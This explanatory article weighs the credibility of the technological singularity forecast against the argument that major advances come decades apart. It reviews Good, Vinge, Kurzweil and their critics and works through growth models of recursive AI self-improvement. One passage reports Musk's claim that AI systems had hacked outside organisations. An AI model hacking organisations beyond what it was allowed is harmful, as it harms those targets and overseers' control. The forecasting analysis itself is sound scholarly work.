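# Is the technological singularity a credible forecast if major advances are decades apart?

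## The singularity forecast and the objection from long intervals

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology, usually through artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast that people can no longer foresee or direct what follows. Forecasts differ on its cause and date, but all require major advances to come faster and faster. A major advance here means a new method or principle that later progress depends on, not a refinement of an existing one.

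The most direct objection to the forecast, the long-interval argument, is that major advances have come decades apart and will continue to do so. If a singularity requires several more of them, it is far off, however quickly refinements arrive in between. The argument's main opponents answer that AI systems could take over research, especially research on AI, and that the intervals would then shorten.

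### Three versions of the forecast

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the simplest mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The process that drives it is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones.

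Good's reasoning leaves open how long people need to build the first such machine and how long each machine needs to design its successor. He did say that the first machine's designers would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, shifted the emphasis from the machine to people's ability to predict what would follow it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's passage and his estimate that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, then draws an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would surpass humans roughly as humans surpassed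 other animals, and would create even more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge argued that existing models of the future are useless beyond that point. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge called events after the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

Vinge thought that AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind might each produce superhuman intelligence. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

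Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, made the broadest claim, that acceleration is a general property of technology and is already under way. In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) argued that each stage of progress goes faster than the last because the more capable methods it inherits become the tools for creating the next. He had presented this "law of accelerating returns" in a 2001 essay, which claimed that the twenty-first century will bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001 (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which contains many charts of past trends, puts the singularity at about 2045. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that by "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see, rather than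 a quantity that becomes infinite.

Different evidence would weaken each version. Proof that technology in general has stopped accelerating would badly damage Kurzweil's forecast but barely affect Good's, which requires only one machine that is good enough at designing machines. The versions also differ on what would count as the singularity's arrival. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that in the summer of 2026 both men suggested it might already have begun, and that Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open mathematical problems. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the idea "laughable" by Good's standard, which requires a machine that can do everything an expert can and much more. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, warned more generally that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat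 behind from any point on it. Because the curve always looks this way, feeling that we are at the turning point is not evidence that we are.

### The premises of the long-interval argument

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A singularity still requires several major advances.
2. Each major advance takes decades.
3. The intervals between advances will not shorten.
4. Therefore a singularity is far off.

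If three more advances are needed and each takes thirty years, the wait is ninety years, but only if the advances have to come one after another. If separate groups can pursue all three at once, the wait could be closer to thirty years than ninety. The objection is therefore strongest when each advance builds on the one before. The ninety-year figure also counts a full thirty years from now to the next advance, though the field may already be most of the way through its current interval.

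Some replies deny premise 1, that several major advances remain. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argues that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. If that is right, the singularity does not have to wait for a long series of discoveries about how the mind works. Others deny the premise because they expect existing AI methods to suffice, given more computing power.

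Premise 2, that each advance takes decades, is open to a different objection, which is that nobody can know whether it is true. Even if the record of past advances is accurate, it may be a poor guide to how long the next one will take.

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all deny premise 3, that the intervals will not shorten. Kurzweil thinks better tools already speed up each successive stage, while Good and Vinge expect the sharp change when the researchers are no longer human. Premise 3 matters most because someone can accept that several advances remain, and that each has taken decades until now, and still reject the conclusion if the intervals are about to shrink.

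### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

The clearest statement of the objection is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They wrote that Kurzweil's law is an extrapolation from past rates of progress, and that such laws "work until they don't". Even if hardware kept improving at the same pace, they argued, running existing software faster would not produce a singularity. That would take much more intelligent software, which in their view required a scientific understanding of human cognition that had barely begun.

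AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three possible routes to human-level software, each of which Allen and Greaves thought unlikely to succeed by 2045: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports the example they used against duplication. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

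They then gave a reason to expect the slow pace to last, which they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they typically need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each question is harder to answer than the last. If the brake is strong, the intervals between major advances would grow, and premise 3 is too favourable to the optimists.

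"The Singularity Isn't Near" also argues that science advances irregularly, with long stretches of slow laboratory work broken by flashes of insight: "Truly significant conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted." This is an effective argument against a date of 2045. It fits less well with the article's claim that the singularity will be "a very long time coming", since an unpredictable breakthrough may also come early. Only the article's argument about the "complexity brake", that progress slows as scientists uncover more complexity, supports a long wait.

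Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine a week later. *Kurzweil responds* complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book, because the article cited only the 2001 essay. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) sets extracts from both sides next to each other, showing where the two really disagreed.

Kurzweil answered the charge that his law is not a physical law by saying that many good laws describe the sum of unpredictable events. Thermodynamics predicts the behaviour of a gas, although nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He argued that single technology projects are similarly unpredictable, while the price and performance of computing follow a smooth path. When one technique runs out, as the shrinking of vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, pressure builds to find the next. The comparison is reasonable for the cost of computing, to which thousands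 of projects contribute. It is much weaker for conceptual breakthroughs, because a gas is predictable only as the average of an enormous number of molecules, and breakthroughs are too few to average out in the same way.

Kurzweil argued that although the brain has about 100 trillion connections, its design has to fit into the genome, which he estimated holds tens of millions of bytes of design information. Most of the structure must therefore be repetition, including roughly a billion similar pattern-recognition units in the cortex. This argument limits how long a description of the design could be, but not how long people will take to work out the design, since even a short computer program can be very hard to decipher.

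He gave less space to his strongest point, that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs the same functions. This contradicts premise 1 as Allen and Greaves stated it, and later developments have supported him. By training large neural networks, engineers produced AI systems that began to solve open problems in mathematics, though nobody had a finished theory of cognition. It remains unclear whether reaching the singularity will require major advances of some other kind.

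Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *The Singularity Is Far*. He explains that he does not spend his life on the singularity, or on the most famous open problem in computer science, because much easier questions that probably have to be answered first are still unsolved. He doubted that a singularity would come before 2045 "or even 2300", and guessed, if forced, that human-level AI would take many centuries or millennia, though he left some room for surprises.

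In the comments below the essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that research breakthroughs are very hard to time, but denied that this favours a late date. He wrote that not knowing how to solve a problem feels like knowing that the solution is distant. Heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years away, or impossible, both a hundred years and five years before it was achieved. This is an equally good argument against Aaronson's centuries and Kurzweil's 2045. Yudkowsky agreed that it applied to Kurzweil's date, and did not think trends in computer hardware could predict when AI would arrive.

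### The waits before and after AI can do research

Allen, Greaves and Aaronson were writing mostly about progress toward human-level AI, which depends on human researchers. Vinge's "still-shorter time scale" refers to the period after that, when machines do the research. The long-interval argument often applies the pace of human research to both periods.

Suppose human researchers need two more major advances before AI can do research by itself, a singularity requires another three after that, and each takes thirty years at the human pace. By the long-interval argument, the singularity is 150 years away. But if automated research cuts each of the last three intervals to one year, the total falls to 63 years, 60 of which pass before AI can do research by itself. Believers in the intelligence explosion could therefore be right about how it unfolds and still have to wait most of a lifetime for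 it to start. If automated research needs no further major advance, however, the slow pace of past human discoveries has little bearing on the date.

The boundary between the periods is blurred in practice, because AI can help human researchers long before it replaces them. Uplift measures this help as the number of times faster people or organisations work with AI than without it. An uplift of two across a whole research process would shorten thirty years to fifteen. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the use of AI to program and optimise itself is "a thing slowly arriving", but added that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and that computing has long had compilers and debuggers. This matters for premise 3 because researchers already had help from the tools of their time during the decades between past advances, so AI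 assistance shortens the intervals only if it speeds research up by more than earlier tools did.

Claims about the later period need separate support. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes a passage in which Kurzweil imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than a human scientist and 1,000 times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would eventually make a century of progress in an hour. The millennium follows from their speed, but a century of progress in an hour is a speedup of nearly 900,000 times, which requires much more than thinking 1,000 times faster. It also assumes that the research has no bottleneck, meaning a necessary step that doesn't speed up with the others, such as an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow.

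The writer and technologist Ramez Naam raised a different doubt about this period in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor would manage only a 19 percent improvement, and the gains would keep shrinking, adding up to just one doubling. There would be no singularity, however short each round of design was. But Naam chose the square as an analogy, and if difficulty grew slowly enough with intelligence, the improvement would still run away.

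Vinge himself described how the handover might never happen. In that scenario, hardware stops improving because nobody automates the increasingly complex work of designing it, and people end up with very powerful machines but no intellectual runaway.

### What a credible forecast requires

Both sides of this dispute accept that a singularity is possible. Aaronson called it compatible with all known laws of physics, and Allen and Greaves supposed that it might one day occur. A credible forecast also needs a stated period and evidence that the singularity will arrive within it.

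The physicist Michael Nielsen showed how far one can get without such evidence. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, splits the forecast into three events: A, people build AI of at least human intelligence within 100 years; B, that AI rapidly and repeatedly raises its own intelligence; C, the result transforms the world. As C requires B and B requires A,

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A),

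where p(B|A) stands for the probability of B given that A has happened. Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put p(A) and p(B|A) anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and p(C|B) anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2 percent, and multiplying the high ends gives about 73 percent. With narrower, more moderate ranges he arrived at roughly 1 to 50 percent.

These limits come almost entirely from a warning against overconfidence rather than from facts about AI. One commenter pointed out that dividing the same story into more steps, and giving each a similar range, would produce a lower answer. Nielsen replied that an extra step only splits one of the existing probabilities in two and leaves their product unchanged. This is mathematically correct, but it does not justify ranges that people assign to each step out of ignorance. His calculation makes a singularity within a century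 hard to dismiss, but it does not make a forecast for any particular decade credible.

The same standard applies to the sceptics, because "far off" is also a forecast. AI Impacts criticised Allen and Greaves on this point, arguing that slow progress and a long way to go do not by themselves mean that researchers will miss a given date. Showing that they will would require comparable measures of what brain science and AI have already achieved and how fast each is advancing.

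## Mathematical models of the time between advances

Premise 3 of the long-interval argument is that the intervals between major advances will not shorten. Simple arithmetic gives the effect of any particular amount of shortening, and a theorem from 2026 gives the exact condition under which progress would become infinite at a definite date. No calculation can settle whether the premise itself is true.

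### Adding up the intervals

Suppose the next major advance is 25 years away and a singularity requires four, each building on the previous one. If every interval lasts 25 years, the four take 100 years. If each interval is half as long as the one before, they take 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + 3.125, or about 47 years. If the halving continued forever, infinitely many advances would fit into 50 years, because each new interval takes up half the time remaining until year 50.

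If each interval is only 10 percent shorter than the last, four advances take 86 years and infinitely many take 250. In general, if the first interval is T and each later one is q times the one before, infinitely many advances take T/(1 − q) in total. With a first interval of 25 years, that is 25/0.5 = 50 years when each interval is half the last, and 25/0.1 = 250 years when each is 10 percent shorter.

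Intervals can also shrink toward zero without adding up to a finite total. Dividing 25 years by 1, 2, 3 and so on gives intervals that begin 25, 12.5, 8.3 and 6.25 years. The first ten advances take 73 years, compared with 163 in the 10 percent sequence. But the total grows without limit, reaching 250 years after about 12,000 advances, whereas the 10 percent sequence fits infinitely many into the same period.

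If no interval can fall below 5 years, the halving sequence becomes 25, 12.5, 6.25, 5, 5, 5 and so on. The first four advances take 49 years instead of 47, and after that two more occur every decade.

| How the intervals change | Years for 4 advances | Years for 10 | Years for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 25 years | 100 | 250 | never |
| Each half the last | 47 | just under 50 | 50 |
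| Each half the last, but never below 5 years | 49 | 79 | never |
| Each 10 percent shorter | 86 | 163 | 250 |
| 25 years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 … | 52 | 73 | never |

The floor on intervals removes the infinity but hardly changes a forecast about four advances. In the 10 percent sequence, it changes nothing for the first 204 years. Proof that intervals cannot shrink to nothing would therefore refute the table's last column but leave the first almost unchanged.

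All these sequences assume that a simple rule continues to hold, and a few data points cannot confirm that. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes an extreme case, Gerald Hawkins's "mindstep equation", which dates fundamental shifts in human thought, or mindsteps. Each interval between mindsteps is a quarter of the one before. The equation puts mindsteps at about AD 11, 1543 and 1926, the next two at about 2022 and 2046, and infinitely many before the end of 2053. Hawkins based it on five data points, and it gives infinitely many mindsteps only because he assumed that the ratio stays at a quarter forever.

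### Growth in continuous time

Most models of explosive growth do not count advances. They describe a quantity A, such as the capability of AI systems, which rises smoothly at a speed that depends on its present level. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kAʳ,

where dA/dt is the speed of improvement, k is a constant and r sets how strongly past improvement helps future improvement. When r = 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. When r is below 1, the percentage falls over time. When r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, which makes the growth super-exponential, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which makes it singular.

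This equation produces the halving intervals from the first example when r = 2, A starts at 1 and k = 1/50. Then A = 1/(1 − t/50), which doubles after 25 years, again 12.5 years later and again after another 6.25, and reaches infinity in year 50. Using the smooth equation with r above 1 therefore assumes that the time between doublings shrinks to zero.

In this family of equations, super-exponential growth is always singular. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) showed that this does not hold for growth equations in general. He replaced kAʳ with an arbitrary positive function f(A) and calculated how long A takes to reach infinity. Each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), the gain divided by the speed, so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If the integral is finite, the growth is singular.

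If f(A) = A log(A), the percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. But the integral is infinite, so A is still finite on every date. It grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially. The range of functions that give super-exponential growth without a singularity is very narrow, since even r = 1.001 in the original equation is enough for a singularity. Ord nonetheless thinks A log(A) could arise naturally. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log(A) because they learn a little from each other, multiplying the two gives A log(A).

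### Ord's theorem

AI systems improve in steps, because researchers or machines have to design, build, test and deploy each successor before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before it can be amplified again, so the volume rises in steps. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a smooth equation to describe the rising volume quite well. A smooth equation describes AI progress less well if each step takes months or years.

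Ord therefore models improvement as a series of rounds. Let Aₙ be the level of capability after n rounds. Each round adds an amount that depends on the level already reached:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

Round n takes time Tₙ, which Ord calls the generation time. He borrowed the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time from one birth, infection or fission to those that follow from it. Round n ends after a total time of T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ.

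His theorem gives two conditions for singular growth, both of which are necessary, and which together are sufficient:

1. The sum of all the generation times is finite.
2. The total improvement over all rounds is unbounded, so that A eventually passes every level.

Ord calls condition 1 the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who worried about completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. The proof is simple and has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds have ended by any given date. Each round added a finite amount, so A is finite on every date. If the times and the improvements both have finite sums, infinitely many rounds end in a finite time, but A never rises above its starting level plus the total improvement. If both conditions hold, A passes any given level after finitely many rounds, and those rounds end before the finite date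 at which all rounds are complete. A therefore grows without limit before that date.

Singular growth is impossible if the generation time is fixed or has any positive lower bound. For example, if a round of improvement can never take less than a day, ten years contain at most about 3,650 rounds, and a finite number of finite improvements gives a finite total, however large each one is.

Growth can still be very fast. If the generation time stays at 25 years, A starts at 1, and each round adds the square of the current level, A rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in 100 years. The next round takes it past three million. The corresponding smooth equation would reach infinity in a finite time, whereas applying the same rule in rounds gives growth that is super-exponential but never singular. Ord calls this combination "the default" once a model takes account of how long a round lasts.

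In this example, the generation time stays at 25 years while the doubling time, which people quote more often, falls toward zero. The first round doubles A in 25 years. The fourth multiplies it by 43, equivalent to one doubling every 4.6 years, and the fifth by 1,807, or one every 2.3 years.

Ord constructed a pair of extreme cases to show how independent the two conditions are. In one, each round multiplies A by 2 to the power A, but there is no singularity because the generation times shrink only as 1/n. In the other, the nth round adds only 1/n, but the process reaches infinity at a finite date because the generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. Whether a singularity occurs therefore depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter, provided the size of the steps doesn't fall too quickly.

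*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a related limit from a continuous model with a delay. In the model, an improvement in AI speeds up research after a time τ, through a successor system. R is the strength of this feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, small gains amplify, but with a fixed delay their growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, however much research is going on. A gain therefore grows by at most a factor of R per development cycle. If R = 2 and a cycle takes six months, the limit is a factor of four per year. More money and researchers bring growth closer to this limit but do not raise it.

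Neither result is directly about major advances. Ord's rounds may consist of refinements, such as a cheaper training run or better tools for an existing model, and a company could complete many of these while the next new principle remained decades away. Defenders of the long-interval argument can therefore accept that the generation time of AI systems is falling, but they have to deny that many quick refinements could together substitute for a major advance or bring one closer.

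Condition 2 also depends on what A measures. Suppose A is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at some kind of task, A goes to infinity, but the share of tasks done correctly only reaches 100 percent. Ord thinks the same is true of a widely used measure from the research organisation METR, the length of task that an AI system can complete. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on the kind of computer work in METR's test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. An infinite value in measures like these is therefore quite possible, but not very important.

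### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, built a model around shrinking intervals between advances. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumes that the price of computing halves every four years when human computer scientists do all the work, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of researchers. Once machines can do research, money can buy more researchers. They make the price of computing fall faster, and the lower price makes it possible to buy still more of them.

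He wrote c for the size of the research community, counting people and machines together and starting at 1, x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for annual spending on machine researchers (unrelated to Burtsev's R). The two equations are

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where A is a constant of about 0.17, chosen to give the four-year halving when c stays at 1. For any positive spending, c reaches infinity at a finite date. With R = 1, which at starting prices would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year, it takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Cutting the budget a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold, because the feedback does most of the work.

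Solomonoff did not expect the infinity in his equations to occur. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. The weak point, he wrote, was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since past price falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He concluded that the research community would be at least 100 times as large within about 11 years, and asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year.

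The 11 years begin only when machine researchers match the human computer science community. Solomonoff expected that people would first need 1 to 50 years to develop a general theory of problem solving, which he called the most critical bottleneck. He expected machines that could improve themselves and read English five to ten years after that, human-level ability in some fields a few years later, and enough machines to match the community after about another ten years. Nearly all the uncertainty about the date therefore comes from the general theory, which people have to discover. His model does not predict when they will discover it, and the long-interval argument applies in full to that wait.

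Ord gives a simpler version of the model, in which computing speed doubles in two years, then in one, then in half a year, and a singularity occurs after four years. This is the same halving sequence with a shorter first interval. Ord adds that improving chips has required growing amounts of labour and capital, and that each new generation takes a certain amount of time to produce, however clever its designers are.

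In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to find out how little feedback a singularity needs. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a constant factor. If people alone produce knowledge, at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers also contribute in proportion to their speed, the curve looks steady for a long time, then bends upward and reaches infinity. An observer in the early part of that curve could not tell from the rate of discovery what follows, so on this model a long record of steady progress is weak evidence for premise 3.

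Moravec thought the first assumption "surely too optimistic", since much new knowledge replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect, so he weakened it. If computing power equals the stock of knowledge, growth is exponential. If it equals the square of the stock, for instance because knowledge both improves each computer and increases the number of computers, the model again produces a singularity.

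A follow-up paper, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), explores the range between these cases. Any exponent above 1 in the growth equation produces a singularity, which comes later as the exponent approaches 1. With an exponent of 1.01, it arrives at time 100, where one unit is the time an exponential curve takes to grow about 2.7-fold. Moravec also found that a growth rate of x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential without a singularity, and that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back.

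Any measurement of AI capability is far too rough to distinguish these borderline cases. At time 10 on Moravec's scale, an exponential curve has risen about 22,000-fold, and the curve with exponent 1.01 is only 1.7 times higher, although only the latter leads to a singularity. Ord concludes more generally that returns over a finite period can neither confirm nor exclude a coming singularity unless one already knows the form of the equation. For example, monthly growth can rise from 10 to 20 and then 30 percent in a process that has no singularity.

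Kurzweil preferred the version in which growth never becomes infinite. In a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, he found it hard to justify an exponent above 1. He proposed that a network of n users is worth n log n, because each user's benefit grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. This function, which Ord later considered plausible for AI researchers, produces double exponential growth. Ord quotes Kurzweil's doubt that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

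That doubt concerns the end of the curve, and an equation with a singularity may still describe the part before it. Sandberg notes that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which physicists treat as limits of the theories, not as reasons to reject them. He also found that Kurzweil's model leaves out any effect of knowledge on computing resources, which it assumes grow at a steady exponential rate. If knowledge increased those resources at all, the model would have a singularity.

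The most famous forecast of a mathematical singularity shows how such an equation can fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. It fitted the data well for many centuries, but Sandberg notes that population has not followed it since 1970. Behaviour changed in a way that the equation left out.

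Sandberg also describes a model in which growth requires faster advances rather than producing them. Geoffrey West and colleagues studied cities, where wealth and invention grow faster than population. A growing city in their model approaches a singularity, but it runs short of resources and collapses unless an innovation raises the limit. After an innovation, the city grows faster and reaches the next crisis sooner, so continued growth requires innovations at ever shorter intervals. The need for innovations does not by itself produce them, and if major advances take decades, the model predicts collapse.

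### A floor under the generation time

Ord considers it very unlikely that people or machines could shorten generation times to arbitrarily near zero. The loops through which AI could improve AI vary widely in length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, designing a better way to train a model takes months, and improving the software that surrounds a model and feeds it tasks can take seconds. The fastest loops also have the narrowest scope. An agent that keeps rewriting its own surrounding software may get somewhat better, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

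If the generation time settles at a minimum and each round still improves A by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate. Ord describes an explosion of this kind in phases, numbered from zero:

- Phase 0: human researchers drive exponential growth at the human pace.
- Phase 1: AI does more and more of the research, the generation time falls, and growth is super-exponential.
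- Phase 2: the generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential at machine pace.
- Phase 3: A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The 25-year example can illustrate the first three. If each round doubles capability, A grows by 2.8 percent a year when rounds take 25 years. The annual rate rises as the rounds shorten, then settles at about 15 percent once they reach the 5-year floor. The super-exponential phase is the period when the rate is rising. How much growth would speed up during this phase depends on how far the generation time can fall, which the theorem does not specify.

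The ceiling in phase 3 might lie far below any limit set by physics. Ord mentions that the best possible neural network may be much less capable than some other design running on the same chips, and that some fields may have no training data. In Burtsev's model, a burst of self-amplification can end because the current research paradigm is running out of opportunities, and a new scientific or architectural breakthrough can start another. The long-interval argument would then still apply to the gaps between bursts, unless AI systems could also produce the breakthroughs.

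### Thinking and physical work

Physical work can be a bottleneck in research, which is one reason the time between advances may have a floor. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, if one part of a task becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the new duration is the original time for the first part divided by s, plus the time for the rest.

Suppose a 25-year interval consists of 20 years of thinking and 5 years of physical work, such as building equipment and running experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the interval falls to 20/100 + 5 = 5.2 years, making research 4.8 times faster. With 5 years of thinking and 20 of physical work, the interval falls only to 5/100 + 20, or about 20 years, making research a quarter faster. Four advances would take about 21 years in the first case and 80 in the second. Even infinitely fast thinking would barely shorten either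 total, because each advance would still require 5 or 20 years of physical work.

Two people could therefore agree completely about how clever AI will become and still disagree by sixty years about when the fourth advance will come, because they disagree about how much of the original 25 years people spent thinking. The record of past advances gives the total length of an interval, but seldom how that time was divided.

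The calculation assumes that thinking and physical work happen one after the other, and that better thinking does not change how much physical work is needed. The second assumption is probably too strict. Researchers who reason better can choose more informative experiments, replace some with simulations and run others side by side. If faster thinking also halved the physical work in the first case, the interval would fall from 5.2 years to 2.7. But if a hundred times as many ideas needed testing in the same laboratories, the queue for equipment would grow, and the interval could be longer than calculated.

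### Advances that arrive at random

In the models so far, the time between advances is fixed. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* criticises the usual growth equation because it is also deterministic and so cannot express uncertainty about the date of an explosion. A simple way to include chance is to treat advances as random arrivals with a constant average rate, as engineers do for calls reaching a telephone exchange.

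Take one advance per 25 years on average, and ask for the probability of at least three within the next 15 years. The expected number in that period is m = 15/25 = 0.6, and the probability of fewer than three is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.977,

so the probability of three or more is about 2 percent. With fixed 25-year intervals starting now it would be zero. If the arrival rate is four times higher, m rises to 2.4 and the probability to 43 percent. Should the higher rate begin only after five years at the old one, the figure is 27 percent.

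The model assumes that the rate is constant once set, that advances arrive independently, and that any three advances would be enough. Under these assumptions, the expected wait for the next advance is always 25 years, however long ago the last one came, so a field is never "due" for a breakthrough. Real advances may well depend on one another. If one discovery leads to the next, advances cluster, and the chance of three within 15 years rises above 2 percent for the same long-run average. The chance is lower if each advance requires years of work that can begin only after the previous one.

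Few people will be certain which rate applies. Someone who gives the fourfold rate a probability of one in five, and the old rate a probability of four in five, should estimate about a 10 percent chance of three advances in 15 years. More than four fifths of that chance comes from the fourfold rate, so the forecast depends mainly on how likely the forecaster thinks it is that research will speed up.

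### A practical singularity

None of the arguments built on these models requires the rate of advance to become infinite. Kurzweil used the early internet to show that even steady exponential growth can transform the world. When the number of connected machines grew from 10,000 to 80,000 in three yearly doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Three doublings from 10 million to 80 million had the same shape on a graph, but they changed how people lived.

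Ord argues that if AI made all research ten times faster and the speedup then stopped growing, a year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, with many of the dangers of an explosion. Intervals of 25 years between advances would shrink to 2.5 years, and four advances would take ten years, even though this growth is not even close to singular in the theorem's sense.

Burtsev's scenarios illustrate how much an intelligence explosion could shorten the time between advances even if it eventually ended. Without feedback from AI to AI research, he assumes that AI reaches general human-level ability after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With the strongest feedback he tried and a fixed delay of half a year, AI reaches human-level ability after 4.5 years and superintelligence about five months later. Even feedback too weak to amplify itself brings superintelligence forward by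 22 years. The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and both thresholds for illustration. None of the scenarios includes an infinity.

The practical effect depends on the minimum interval between advances. An advance every 5 years would be fast by historical standards, though people could probably still follow it. If the minimum were one month, the intervals in the halving sequence would reach it shortly before year 50. The following year would bring twelve major advances, as many as 300 years bring at the original pace, but by Ord's theorem the growth would still not be singular.

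## Historical records of how long major advances took

Premises 2 and 3 of the long-interval argument are partly claims about the past. If major advances have always come decades apart, that is some reason to expect the next ones to do the same. Kurzweil draws the opposite conclusion from history, since his charts show the intervals shrinking since life began. The machine learning record is more useful, though it covers only about seventy years, because it shows what researchers were waiting for.

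### Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* contains a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in biological and technological evolution. According to *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the horizontal axis gives the number of years before the present, and the vertical axis gives the number of years until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, so moving a given distance along either one always multiplies the number of years by the same factor. The points lie close to a straight line, with more recent events followed sooner by the next. Kurzweil concluded that evolution has been speeding up for billions of years, and that technology continued the acceleration that began in biology.

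The journalist Kevin Drum accepted most of Kurzweil's case but noticed that the trend line for the time between major advances stopped about 30 years before Kurzweil's book appeared. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Drum extended the line to the month before the article and found that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart.

The chart's construction produces this result. On a straight line of this kind, the interval after an event is a fixed fraction of the event's age. If the fraction is half, an event 10,000 years ago is followed by another 5,000 years later, and an event two weeks ago is followed by another a week later. This is the halving sequence again, with infinitely many events before the date from which ages are measured.

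The technology writer Kevin Kelly concluded that a singularity of this sort is always near. He argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening then. Kelly thought an ordinary time axis was no better because every point on an exponential curve looks like the turning point, which Anil Seth also pointed out.

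Kurzweil replied that Drum's extension was "utterly invalid". A logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot extend into the future, and he had meant the chart only to show past acceleration. He wrote that forecasters should plot time on a linear axis and then check that the underlying technology will not reach its limits. He pointed to another of his charts, which shows how quickly people adopted inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone.

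This removes the basis for Drum's weekly inventions. But if the chart can't be extended, it also can't be used to date a singularity, so Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 has to rest on other trends, such as the price of computing. Adoption times are a poor substitute because they measure how fast people buy inventions such as telephones, not how long inventors take to come up with the next major advance.

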